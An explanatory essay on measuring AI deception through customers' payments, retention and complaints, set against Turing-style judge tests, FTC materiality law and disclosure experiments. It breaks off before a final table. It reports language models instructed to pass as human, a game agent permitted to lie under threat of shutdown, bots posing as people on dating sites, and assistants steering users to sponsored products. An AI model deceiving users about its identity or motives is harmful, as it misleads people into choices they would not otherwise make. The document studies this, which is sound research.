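# Payments, retention and complaints as measures of AI deception

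## What it means to measure deception by behaviour

Software that holds conversations can lead people to believe things that are false, including that they are talking to a person. Researchers usually test for this with judges. In a Turing-style test, based on the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, people hold a conversation and then judge whether the other party was human or machine. An outcome-based measure is based on whether people pay, stay, cancel or complain. This is appealing because people who spend money lose something if they are wrong. But people also spend money for many other reasons, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting these measures.

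Here is an example of each kind of event. In a test, a judge exchanges text messages with an unknown party for five minutes and decides that the party is human. On a dating site, a man gets a message from a woman's profile, finds that he cannot reply without buying a membership, and buys one. The site's staff invented the woman in the profile, and software generated the message. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, alleged much the same of the dating site Ashley Madison in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016).

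The judge's verdict is direct evidence of belief, because the organisers asked whether the other party was human or a machine. But it could still be a guess, since a judge who is nearly certain and a judge who is choosing at random can both tick "human". The judge also knew that the other party might be a machine, which few customers have in mind when they open a message. The answer had no consequences for the judge, and the test doesn't show whether the judge would have paid for anything or confided anything because of that belief.

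The payment is a real decision, made with real money by someone who was not trying to spot bots, but nobody asked him what he believed. He may have paid because he thought the sender was a woman who wanted to meet him. He may just as easily have been planning to join all week, or have half suspected a bot and thought the other profiles were worth the price. The site records the payment the same way in each case.

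### What counts as deception

For measurement purposes, deception is causing someone to hold a false belief in a way that serves the deceiver's aim, whether through a statement, an omission or the design of a product.

Deception requires a false belief. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classes "deceive" as a success verb, meaning that an act counts as deceiving only if a particular result follows. If nobody believes a bot's claim to be human, its operator has only attempted to deceive, however much money comes in. The means hardly matter. A person can deceive by wearing a police uniform, by keeping silent, or by making a true remark chosen to mislead, such as booking a restaurant table as "Dr." in the hope of passing for a physician. Several of the entry's definitions also count keeping someone in a false belief he already had. These cover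 an operator whose customers assume, without prompting, that the sender is human, and who deliberately leaves that assumption uncorrected.

A customer who haggles with a sales agent and never wonders whether it is software is a harder case, because he may hold no false belief at all. The entry distinguishes ignorance from error, as in not knowing the capital of Estonia versus believing that it is Riga. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant deceives him. If the customer were asked a yes-or-no question afterwards, he might make up his answer on the spot.

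Philosophers also disagree about whether deception requires intent. Many hold that nobody can deceive by accident, and use "mislead" as the wider word. The question is harder for machines, because it is unclear whether software intends anything. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoided this problem by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, without requiring that the system have beliefs or goals. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts that this definition works for sorting risks but finds it too coarse to explain why a model misled anyone. A model may repeat a popular misconception because the false sentence was the likelier continuation of the text, or it may favour a false sentence because of the sentence's effect on the listener, and the two can look identical from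 outside.

The objection has less force for someone studying payments, since the customer loses money either way. Its force also depends on the software. A scripted bot sends messages that people wrote in advance, so any intent belongs to the company's staff, and courts have long experience of deciding what staff intended. A large language model composes its own sales talk, and possibly nobody at the company has read the sentence that misled the customer. Intent can then be disputed even when the customer clearly held a false belief.

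The definition excludes plain error. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, separates error from deception in a workable way. Its annotators look for a specific statement to the user that materially misleads about the task, the agent's actions or their outcome, and they check it against the record of what the agent did. They do not count failed tasks, tool errors, honest expressions of doubt, or reliance on corrupted data that the model had no reason to distrust. By this standard, a shop's chatbot that gives a wrong delivery date because the warehouse database was wrong has made a mistake but has not deceived the customer.

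Honest persuasion is not deception either, and it is a bigger problem for measuring deception by sales, because both can raise revenue. A sales bot may outsell the human staff because it knows the whole catalogue and answers at three in the morning. Revenue then rises without any customer being wrong about anything.

A user who subscribes to a companion chatbot, knows that it is software and enjoys talking to it as if to a friend has no false belief about its identity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) makes the general point that people can say false things without lying in jokes, fiction and role play. The chatbot's character may complain of a hard day at the office, but the user knows that this is fiction. Even if his payments are large and regular, they are not evidence that he mistook a machine for a human.

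### Identity, content and advertising

The companion user could still be deceived in another way, for instance if the chatbot told him that the price would double at midnight when it would not. This would be content deception, which is misleading someone about a product, a fact or the speaker's motive, whether or not that person knows that a machine is speaking. Identity deception is leading someone to believe that a machine is a human. It can occur without content deception, as when a bot that passes for a human gives only accurate information about the goods.

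A judge's verdict of "human" or "machine" can measure only deception about identity, whereas a payment can reflect deception about identity, about what the customer will get, or both. The two are hard to separate on a dating site, because a fake profile misleads the customer about who is writing and about his chances of meeting anyone.

Deception about motive is the least familiar sort of content deception. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addressed it in a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it put out for comment in July 2026. According to a law firm summary, Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company may be deceiving its users if it steers a system's answers towards an objective, ideological or otherwise, that they did not request and would not reasonably expect,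 unless it tells them prominently enough to change what they expect. Hallucinations, the false outputs that arise from technical limitations, would not in themselves be a violation, although misstating how often they occur might be. A Turing-style test would not detect this kind of steering, because the users already know that they are talking to a machine.

The phrase "AI deception" is also used in news about companies' false claims for their AI products. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total to settle allegations that they had deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes such cases, including one over DoNotPay's "robot lawyer", from the new concern with what AI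 systems tell their users. In the older kind of case, people deceive other people about a machine, usually in advertisements, so the money customers lose does not measure whether the machine would mislead anyone in conversation.

### Materiality in US consumer law

Consumer law contains the nearest thing to an official outcome-based standard. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce, and the FTC (1983) explained how it understands "deceptive" in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to the chairman of a congressional committee from which two commissioners dissented. The test has three elements:

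1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The consumer in question is one who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, which means that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about a product.

The FTC (2016) restated the same test more than thirty years later, and Arnold & Porter expects that test to apply to any case brought under the 2026 proposal.

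The second element judges a practice by its effect on reasonable consumers, not the most credulous ones. In an example the FTC took from a 1963 case, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker who sells it under that name has not legally deceived them. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, however, so a bot can be unlawful even if it doesn't fool most customers. When a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react.

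The FTC treats materiality and injury as the same concept, and defines both by behaviour: consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently but for the deception. This test compares what buyers did with what they would have done had they known the truth. It would distinguish the dating-site member who paid because of the invented woman from the one who was going to join anyway. The FTC also takes consumers' preferences as given, so if customers would rather write to a human than to a machine, nobody has to show that the preference is sensible. The affected conduct doesn't have to be a purchase. For example, a 1982 complaint against Volkswagen concerned inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter.

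The FTC can often find a practice deceptive without measuring how buyers behaved. It asks whether the practice is likely to mislead, and need not prove that any buyer was misled. It presumes that express claims, implied claims the seller meant to make, and information about central matters such as safety or cost are material. Where no presumption applies, it may call for evidence of materiality. This can be a reliable consumer survey, credible testimony, or a price premium, which means that the product with the advertised feature costs more than an otherwise comparable product without it. The price premium is a behavioural measure, but the FTC can use the other kinds of evidence instead, without data on what people bought. A legal finding of deception is therefore poor evidence of how many people held a false belief.

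The FTC has found it deceptive for sales representatives to misstate why they have made contact, a practice known as a "door opener", even though the buyer learns the truth before buying anything. Someone who checked only what customers believed when they paid would miss this deception. A money-back guarantee is also no defence to a charge of deceptive advertising, because returning goods takes the customer time and money.

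The FTC does give weight to one market outcome, repeat purchases. When a product is inexpensive, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, the agency looks closely before it brings a case, because sellers who want repeat customers have little incentive to lie. This reasoning seems right, but it assumes that customers can discover a lie, and a man who cannot tell an invented correspondent from a real one cannot do so, however often he renews his subscription.

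Some AI researchers define deception as requiring a change in behaviour. *AI Deception* (2025), a later work with the same short title as the paper by Park and colleagues, counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that alter the receiver's actions in the signaler's favour. By this definition, a person who takes a bot for a human but doesn't act on that belief has not been deceived. He has been deceived under the plainer definition, which doesn't require a change in behaviour, but a count of payments will leave him out.

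*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) goes further and treats "accepting" a falsehood as acting as though it were true, with no claim about what is in anyone's mind. A payment alone doesn't establish acceptance in this sense, since a man may buy a membership because he thinks the woman is real or simply because he wants a membership. Telling the two apart again requires the FTC's counterfactual, which is what he would have done without the false belief.

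### Three signals, and what they might measure

Three kinds of behaviour recur in the evidence. Payment is a customer's decision to spend money, or more money, after contact with the software. Retention is whether, and for how long, a customer keeps using the software or paying for it. A complaint is a customer's objection, which may include a demand for a refund, and it requires the customer to notice something wrong and take the trouble to report it. The three do not always rise together. Both successful deception and a good product can raise payments and retention without producing complaints.

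Anyone who claims that payments, retention and complaints are better than judges must say what they measure better. One candidate is belief, which researchers can also estimate without using payments. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) used a language model as a judge to estimate the listener's beliefs at every turn of a dialogue, and the score was the distance between those beliefs and the facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured belief separately from what the AI got participants to do, since people can change their minds without acting or comply without being persuaded. Participants placed their views on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers distinguished people who crossed the midpoint from people whose existing view grew stronger. Neither belief change nor behaviour measures deception by itself,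 because honest argument can change both.

A Turing-style test measures whether an alert person can tell a machine from a human. A customer's payment is weak evidence of this, because the customer has given no opinion on the question. Payments might be better evidence of materiality, which is whether a false belief changes what people do when they are off guard, and how many people it affects in this way. To show materiality, the evidence must identify payments that customers would not have made had they known the truth.

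## What Turing-style tests and judge panels measure

In the game that Turing described in 1950, a judge in a separate room exchanges typed messages with two contestants, known to the judge only as X and Y. In his opening example, the contestants are a man and a woman, and the judge must work out which is which. The man pretends to be a woman, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether judges would go wrong as often as before. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) counts a machine as passing if judges do no better against it than against the men.

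Most later organisers have used a fixed pass mark instead. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, and some people concluded that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges. On this basis, the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Turing's death announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) considered the 30% mark arbitrary and used 50%, the rate expected if judges guessed.

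Researchers now run the Turing test in two forms. In the two-party form, a judge chats with one witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. In the three-party form, the judge chats with a human and a machine side by side, knows that there is one of each, and has to pick the human. The usual time limit in both is five minutes.

A rate of 50% means different things in the two forms of the test. A two-party judge can call every witness human, or every witness a machine, so we have to compare the machine's rate with the rate for real humans to interpret it. A three-party judge has to pick one of two witnesses as the human, so if a machine wins half of its games, judges can't tell it from a person. But inattentive judges would also produce 50%. To guard against this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and counted a model as passing only if the judges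 reliably identified ELIZA as a machine.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

For the 2024 study, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Some acted as human witnesses, and each of the others questioned a single witness for five minutes. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to play a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games, which met the pass mark and was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They took real humans for humans in 67%, a statistically significant difference, so as a group they could still tell GPT-4 and humans apart to some extent.

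The three-party form removes this ambiguity. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two such experiments, one with undergraduates and one with Prolific workers. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a replication with a longer time limit. In the original experiments, 284 people played eight rounds each, four as judge and four as human witness, producing 1,023 usable games. A typical game had eight messages and lasted just over four minutes. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture, judges picked it over the real human in 73% of its games.

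In the replication, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, and nobody could stop before fifteen minutes had passed. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5. The table shows the share of games in which judges took each witness for the human. "Persona" means the model had instructions to play a particular kind of person.

| Witness | Two-party, 5 minutes (2024) | Three-party, 5 minutes (2025) | Three-party, 15 minutes (2026) |
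|---|---|---|---|
| Real human | 67% | n/a | n/a |
| ELIZA | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5, persona | 50% | | |
| GPT-4, persona | 54% | | |
| GPT-4o, no persona | | 21% | |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | | 36% | |
| GPT-4.5, persona | | 73% | |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | | 38% | |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5, persona | | | 59% |

The persona mattered about as much as the choice of model. GPT-4.5 won twice as many games with the persona as without it, even though the plainer instructions also told the model it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge. The researchers had chosen the persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, so these results are for models given an effective persona.

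### Do short chats flatter the machine?

Four minutes of small talk may be too little to expose a machine. Comparing GPT-4.5's 73% with GPT-5's 59% doesn't test this, because the model changed along with the time limit. LLaMa's results allow a fairer comparison, since Jones and Bergen tested it with the same persona on Prolific workers both times. It won 65% of its games at five minutes and 56% at fifteen, but with about 140 to 150 games on each side, chance could account for the drop. ELIZA's rate among Prolific workers also fell, from 27% to 17%, so judges probably get a little better with more time, though fifteen minutes was still not enough for them to pick out either language model.

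Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result with no time limit. They put judges and contestants in separate supervised rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and 36 of the 37 judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. When they ran Turing's game of the man and the woman, only 16 of 37 judges were right. The model failed badly by Turing's own comparison, since it misled far fewer judges than the men did.

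Temtsin and colleagues' data give little support to their suggestion that short time limits may explain why other researchers reported passes. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, and their games against the machine averaged about fourteen minutes, slightly less than the fixed fifteen in the replication that GPT-5 and LLaMa passed. The model and its instructions seem a more likely explanation for the different results. Their model, GPT-4-Turbo, was older and was told to use formal language in answers of up to two sentences, which is close to what people expect of a machine.

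Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested the same model in two ways. They told a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to act human. When people chatted with it alone for two minutes, 18 of 41 identified it as a machine. When people chatted for five minutes with the model and a human side by side, 22 of 31 correctly identified which was the machine. The people in the longer test had also passed a quiz on the instructions and could earn a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. Because the researchers made all these changes at once, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the extra three minutes. Having a human for comparison may well have helped more.

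The three-party test is stricter, but the two-party test is closer to commercial life in that a customer on a dating site or in a sales chat has no human to compare the AI with.

### What a verdict leaves out

Jones and Bergen call the test a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people into believing that it is a real person. The models were following instructions to pass as human, and Jones describes the test as "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The results therefore measure ability, not how often a chatbot on a real website would claim to be human, which depends largely on what its operator wants.

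The judges' suspicion also shaped the conversations. In 19% of games they asked outright whether a witness was human. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried commands such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions, which few people do when chatting with someone they hope to meet.

The students received course credit, and the Prolific workers received pay that did not depend on accuracy. Jones and Bergen suggest that future researchers offer incentives to see whether people become more discerning when more is at stake. Rahimov and colleagues did pay a 50-cent bonus, but that is far less than the price of a membership.

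The judges were only trying to identify a machine, so their verdicts do not measure content deception. A witness may have invented a job and a home town, but the researchers did not record which of these claims the judge believed.

Even for identity deception, the win rate is only a relative measure. GPT-4.5's 73% is how often judges chose it over a human witness, not the share of people who would believe it was human if they met it alone. If both witnesses in every game were completely convincing, every judge would take either one for a human, yet the machine would win only half of its games. The win rate also depends on what judges expect. Jones and Bergen explain the 73% by saying that GPT-4.5 matched judges' expectations of a person better than many real people did, and they note that the human witnesses might have done as well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.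 Expectations of machines matter too, and some judges picked ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

### Are the results a lower bound?

Jones and Bergen argued in 2024 that their results are probably a lower bound on the potential for deception in natural settings, where people may not be alert to deception or focused on detecting it. If they were right, GPT-4 would fool more than 54% of people who had no warning. They tested only people who had been warned, so this is an inference.

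One of their figures does support it. The judges took a third of the real humans for machines. People with no reason to suspect a machine would surely make that mistake much less often, and if they accept more of the humans, they will probably accept more of the machines too.

But some of the "human" verdicts were probably close to guesses, so the 54% isn't a count of people who held a false belief. The judges who took GPT-4 for a human reported 73% confidence on average, which leaves room for considerable doubt. A customer who gets no warning may never wonder whether they are talking to a machine, and some people realize it only in hindsight. Without a warning, more people should fail to notice a machine, but that doesn't necessarily mean more people will believe it is human.

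Real settings also have safeguards that the test lacked. A man who has written to a woman for three weeks can ask for a phone call, and a customer about to spend a large sum has a reason to check. Commercial software also has to do a job, such as answering questions about stock and delivery, whereas GPT-4 could chat, dodge questions and claim not to care. The researchers had also delayed GPT-4's replies so that it didn't type at an inhuman speed, and had given it the most successful instructions from an earlier study.

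The study therefore makes it believable that, in a brief text chat, at least half of people who hadn't been warned would fail to notice a machine as well disguised as this one. It doesn't establish a minimum for how many would actively believe they were talking to a human, or for how well any given company's bot would do.

### Looking for a liar instead of a machine

Judges can also look for content deception if they know from the start that they are talking to machines. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which a player questions two AI agents about a fictional incident, such as an offensive message sent from a festival's e-mail account. Both agents run on GPT-4.1. One is instructed to answer truthfully, and the other is allowed, but not required, to lie. Both are told that the player will shut down whichever agent seems guilty. The player can ask each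 agent up to four questions, and neither agent sees the other's answers.

Visitors to an Italian science festival completed 415 games over three days and found the liar in 56.6% of them, slightly better than guessing. Asking more questions didn't reliably help. Players who accused an agent outright did worse than those who didn't (51% against 60%), perhaps because they had already made up their minds, or because the accusation gave the liar a chance to deny it convincingly.

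On average, the deceptive agent gave slightly shorter answers, hedged more, and asked the player questions in return three times as often as the truthful one. A simple statistical classifier using only such features of style identified the liar 75.6% of the time. Choosing the agent that used fewer words would have been right in 60.8% of games. Players instead mostly compared the two stories or asked about facts, which a good liar can prepare for.

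The comparison is a little unfair to the players, because the researchers trained the classifier on games in which they already knew who was lying, while the players had no training. The clues it uses may also be specific to GPT-4.1, to Italian or to these three stories. Still, the gap suggests that people can miss deception that is detectable from the transcript.

RogueAI comes closer than a Turing-style test to measuring what a customer needs to know, whether to trust the speaker. But its players were also warned, and the problem is worse here because they knew that exactly one agent was allowed to lie and could compare it with an honest one. A wrong verdict also doesn't show that the player believed any particular lie, because someone may doubt everything both agents say and still shut down the wrong one.

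### Do judges' scores predict payments?

Companies rarely ask whether their chatbots could pass for human. More often, they have people or another AI model score conversations for qualities such as empathy and accuracy, hoping that better scores mean better results. Whether they do depends on the scores' criterion validity, or how well the scores predict the outcomes they are meant to stand for.

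*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI model gave higher scores to sales conversations that led to payment. The conversations came from a large Chinese matchmaking service, where parents pay to find partners for their adult children. Memberships cost from 469 yuan a month to 1,688 yuan a year. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and human consultants from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. Of these conversations, 25 had ended in a verified payment.

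They had, slightly. The average overall score was 2.82 for conversations that led to payment and 2.46 for the rest. As a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, that comes to 0.272. Two of the dimensions did better individually than the overall score:

| Dimension | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.368 |
| Pacing (knowing when to press on and when to wait) | 0.354 |
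| Empathy | 0.178 |
| Accuracy about the product and price | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.018 |
| Overall score | 0.272 |

Only the top two correlations remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing seven dimensions. They say the overall score correlated less strongly with payment because it included memory, which had almost nothing to do with payment and so added noise. When they gave pacing 40% of the weight and memory none, the correlation rose to 0.351. Their explanation is arithmetically plausible, but they did not test whether the difference between 0.272 and 0.368 was larger than chance would produce, and with 60 conversations it may not have been.

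The sample also makes the scores look more useful than they would be in practice. Buyers made up 42% of the sample but only about 0.5% of the 59,316 conversations in the company's records. The researchers deliberately included extra buyers, which is normal when an outcome is rare, but the correlation would be far smaller with the real mix of customers, even if the scores separated buyers from non-buyers just as well. The researchers also drew the buyers from a pool of "golden" conversations, which may not have been typical sales.

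It also isn't clear what the higher scores reflect. Chen and colleagues point out that a parent who already wants to buy is easy to talk to, which could make the consultant's pacing look good. The scores would then measure the customer's willingness rather than the consultant's skill. The evidence also comes from only one company, and an AI model was the only judge.

An earlier pilot at the same company shows how easily sample selection can distort such comparisons. The researchers picked human conversations from completed sales and AI conversations for high engagement. The AI agent scored higher than the human consultants but sold nothing, so higher scores appeared to go with weaker sales. The pattern reversed when the researchers looked only at human sellers.

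The main limitation for measuring deception is that the judge scored salesmanship. The item on its list closest to honesty was accuracy about the product and price, and its correlation with payment was too weak to distinguish from zero. Consultants could score well on needs and pacing whether they told the truth or exploited a parent's fears. Chen and colleagues noted that the human consultants routinely created a sense of scarcity when closing a sale. In a separate set of 30 "golden" conversations, half showed a loss of trust after the purchase and 43% mentioned a refund. This doesn't prove that anyone lied to these customers, but it means a conversation can count as a success by the payment measure and still leave the customer feeling misled.

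The study also doesn't show whether a machine that does well in a Turing-style test would sell more, because all the sellers in the main sample were human and nobody asked the parents what they believed. Jones and Bergen did ask people what they believed, but didn't try to sell them anything.

### Proposals to let markets judge

If judges' scores predict payments poorly, one response is to drop the judges and measure earnings instead. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. According to Fortune (2023), the AI would have to come up with a product, write a business plan, find manufacturers and list the item for sale. Suleyman wanted to know what an AI can do in the world rather than what it can say.

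That is a reasonable test of planning and execution, but it wouldn't measure deception, and Suleyman doesn't claim it would. An AI could reach the million by selling a good garlic press at a fair price or by using fake reviews to sell one that breaks in a week, and it would pass either way. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to check what the buyers believed about the garlic press and whether it was true.

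The "economic Turing test" associated with Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, involves a false belief about identity, which makes it look more promising at first. According to tmfnk's interview notes, *Lenny's Podcast*, an AI passes the test for a role when a company would hire it on a three-month contract without knowing it is a machine. Mann's threshold for a fundamental economic shift is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money. According to Lenny's Newsletter, which published the interview, he meant the test as a way to recognise artificial general intelligence, which he thought likely by 2027 or 2028.

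Like the screen in a blind audition, the employer's ignorance keeps prejudice against machines out of the decision, so the company judges only the work. A company that assumes it has hired a person holds a false belief, but the contract doesn't show that the belief made any difference. Some employers would cancel on learning the truth, and others would gladly hire more. Mann's test counts both cases as a pass, although only the employers who would cancel signed because of the false belief.

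## How a payment can be turned into a measure of deception

To separate the employers who would cancel from those who would hire more, someone would have to tell a random selection of them the truth and see what they did.

Sales figures need a comparison, since revenue alone doesn't show whether any customer held a false belief. The FTC's test is whether consumers would have chosen differently without the deception. Orhun (2016), commenting at an FTC conference on one attempt to apply this test, asked what those choices should be compared with ("Than what?"). For a bot that passes as human, the natural comparison is the same bot selling the same thing at the same price to customers who know it is a bot.

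### Hiding the machine's identity or stating it

A researcher randomly assigns customers to two groups that deal with the same bot. One group is told nothing about what the bot is, while the other sees a notice at the start saying that it is software. The disclosure effect is the difference in average spending between the two groups. People who were already planning to join turn up about equally often in both groups, so their spending cancels out when we subtract one average from the other.

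To see what it contains, divide the customers by what they would believe if nobody corrected them. Let p be the deceived share, meaning the fraction who would take the bot for a human, and let s be the average amount by which the notice lowers their spending. The other customers, a fraction 1 − p, hold no false belief, and u is the average amount by which the notice lowers their spending. Then:

disclosure effect = p × s + (1 − p) × u

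If a notice affects people only by correcting a false belief, it does nothing to customers who don't have one. In that case u is zero, and:

disclosure effect = deceived share × average change in spending among the deceived

Two imaginary bots each bring in $5.00 per customer while their identity is hidden. Bot A fools 90% of people, but few of them care much, and learning the truth would change their spending by only $1 each. Bot B fools 20%, perhaps the ones who hope to meet the woman in the profile, and learning the truth would change their spending by $10 each.

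| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending, identity hidden | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Average spending, identity stated | $4.10 | $3.00 |
| Disclosure effect per customer | $0.90 | $2.00 |
| Deceived share | 90% | 20% |
| Change in spending per deceived customer | $1 | $10 |

A panel of judges would rank A as far more deceptive than B. The payment measure puts B at more than twice A, and raw sales don't distinguish them. They differ because the panel counts deceived people, while the payment measure weights each deceived person by how much the false belief changed their spending. The payment measure therefore captures a deception's commercial effect and can show which bot earns more by hiding what it is. It would badly mislead anyone who used it to estimate how many people were deceived.

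Researchers also cannot use the payments to work out how many people were deceived. Bot A's $0.90 could come from 9% of customers at $10 each or from 1% at $90. To find out which, researchers would have to ask customers separately what they believed.

Opposite reactions can also cancel out in the average. Some people would rather discuss debt or an embarrassing illness with software, and might buy more if they knew they were talking to a bot. If learning the truth would make half of the deceived customers spend $5 less and the other half $5 more, the disclosure effect is zero, however many people the bot fooled. *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) makes a related point about warning labels, whose value to consumers depends on how they change both the average and the spread of people's mistakes.

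The same calculation works for content deception if the notice states the hidden fact instead of the speaker's identity. In the book-choice experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), for example, the hidden fact was that an AI shopping assistant had instructions to steer people towards sponsored books.

### What a notice does besides correcting a belief

Getting from the longer formula to the shorter one requires assuming that u is zero. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, called an intervention that meets this assumption a "pure nudge", meaning that it informs the uninformed and has no other effect. They described the assumption as perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach.

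Real notices have other effects. A box that appears before the conversation interrupts people, some of whom leave, and it may make the company look cheap. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, proposed that disclosing AI use hurts a project because backers think its creator is less competent and suspect the creator of overselling the AI. Any customers in the 1 − p group who had never wondered who was writing also learn something new from the notice.

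Some evidence suggests that people without a false belief also react to disclosure. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust whether or not people already suspected it. Suspicion is weaker than knowledge, so those who suspected it may still have learned something from the notice, and trust is not the same as spending. Still, it would be rash to assume that u is zero.

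Even a small u matters, especially for the least deceptive bots. If the notice costs $0.50 per undeceived customer, bot A's disclosure effect rises from $0.90 to $0.95 and bot B's from $2.00 to $2.40. A bot that fools nobody would have a spurious disclosure effect of $0.50.

A notice can also raise sales, as the closest precedent for this method shows. In *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, Sahni and Nair (2016) tested whether people mistake paid listings for ordinary search results. For about six weeks in 2014, they randomly varied what 265,975 users of the restaurant-search app Zomato saw. Some users saw no paid listings, while others saw them with no label, with the usual small label ("Ad" or "Sponsored"), or with the label and a bright, hard-to-miss highlight. If users with the usual label behaved like users with no label, the label was failing to prevent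 deception. If they behaved like users who saw the highlight, there was no sign of deception.

They behaved more like the users who saw the highlight. But the share of users who called an advertised restaurant was 0.031% when the listing had no label and 0.068% when it said "Ad". Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a negative disclosure effect, as though hiding the advertising had lost the restaurants customers. Sahni and Nair's explanation is that diners take paid advertising as a sign of a good restaurant. A chatbot notice could work in a similar way if customers give the company credit for being open.

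Sahni and Nair found "no evidence of deception" under the usual labels, which is weaker than finding that there was none. Calls were rare, and the margin of error was wide enough that the highlight could have cut them by about 40%. Orhun also pointed out a change that isn't visible in the totals. Without a label, people deciding whether to call gave less weight to a restaurant's average rating and more to its number of ratings, so they chose different restaurants.

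The method also assumes that customers read the notice and believe it. If only half of them do, the other half of the informed group is still deceived, and bot B's disclosure effect drops from $2.00 to $1.00 although the bot is as deceptive as before. Allcott and Taubinsky told shoppers about the running costs of lightbulbs, both online and in a home-improvement store, and got different results. In the online experiment, which was designed to make sure that people understood the information, the energy-saving bulb's market share rose by about 12 percentage points. In the store, the effect was too small to detect and probably no more than about 5 points. Inattention in the store may explain the gap, though shoppers there could also have learned about running costs on their own.

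People may read a disclosure and not believe it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some participants who were told that a human had written a comment suspected AI because the text was too polished, and some who were told that it was AI decided that a human had written it because it had typos and emotional language. Similarly, users may still think a dating bot is human after it is disclosed as AI if it makes spelling mistakes.

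Finally, the notice must not replace one false belief with another. A customer who learns that he is talking to software may wrongly conclude that it will lose his order. The disclosure effect then includes any change in payment caused by the new mistake. This seems to have happened in *Machines vs. Humans*, where telling people that a sales caller was a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who were told considered the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although undisclosed bots sold as well as proficient human staff.

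The reaction also depends on what else people see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research in which unlabelled items gained credibility when other items carried a warning, and in which calling an Airbnb profile AI-written lowered trust only among people who thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. A dating site that labelled half of the profiles each member sees would therefore make the other half more convincing. The site should instead assign each member to see the label on all profiles or on none.

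### Controls for these problems

The simplest control is a placebo notice. The comparison group also sees a box at the start of the chat, with the same size and timing, but its text is unrelated to identity. It might say how long the company keeps transcripts, for example. Both groups are then interrupted in the same way, so the effect of the interruption cancels out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) describes a similar choice in economics between a "passive" control group, which gets no information, and an "active" one, which gets different information. A placebo can't remove effects that come from the word "software" itself, including any impression that the company is cheap or the service poor.

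A two-by-two design gets at some of those. It crosses who speaks with who is said to speak, so that each customer deals with a human or a machine and hears that it is one or the other. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* explains why both factors have to vary. Most studies of labels use the same material throughout, usually human-made, and so can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the actual source. Here is what such an experiment might produce, in average spending per customer:

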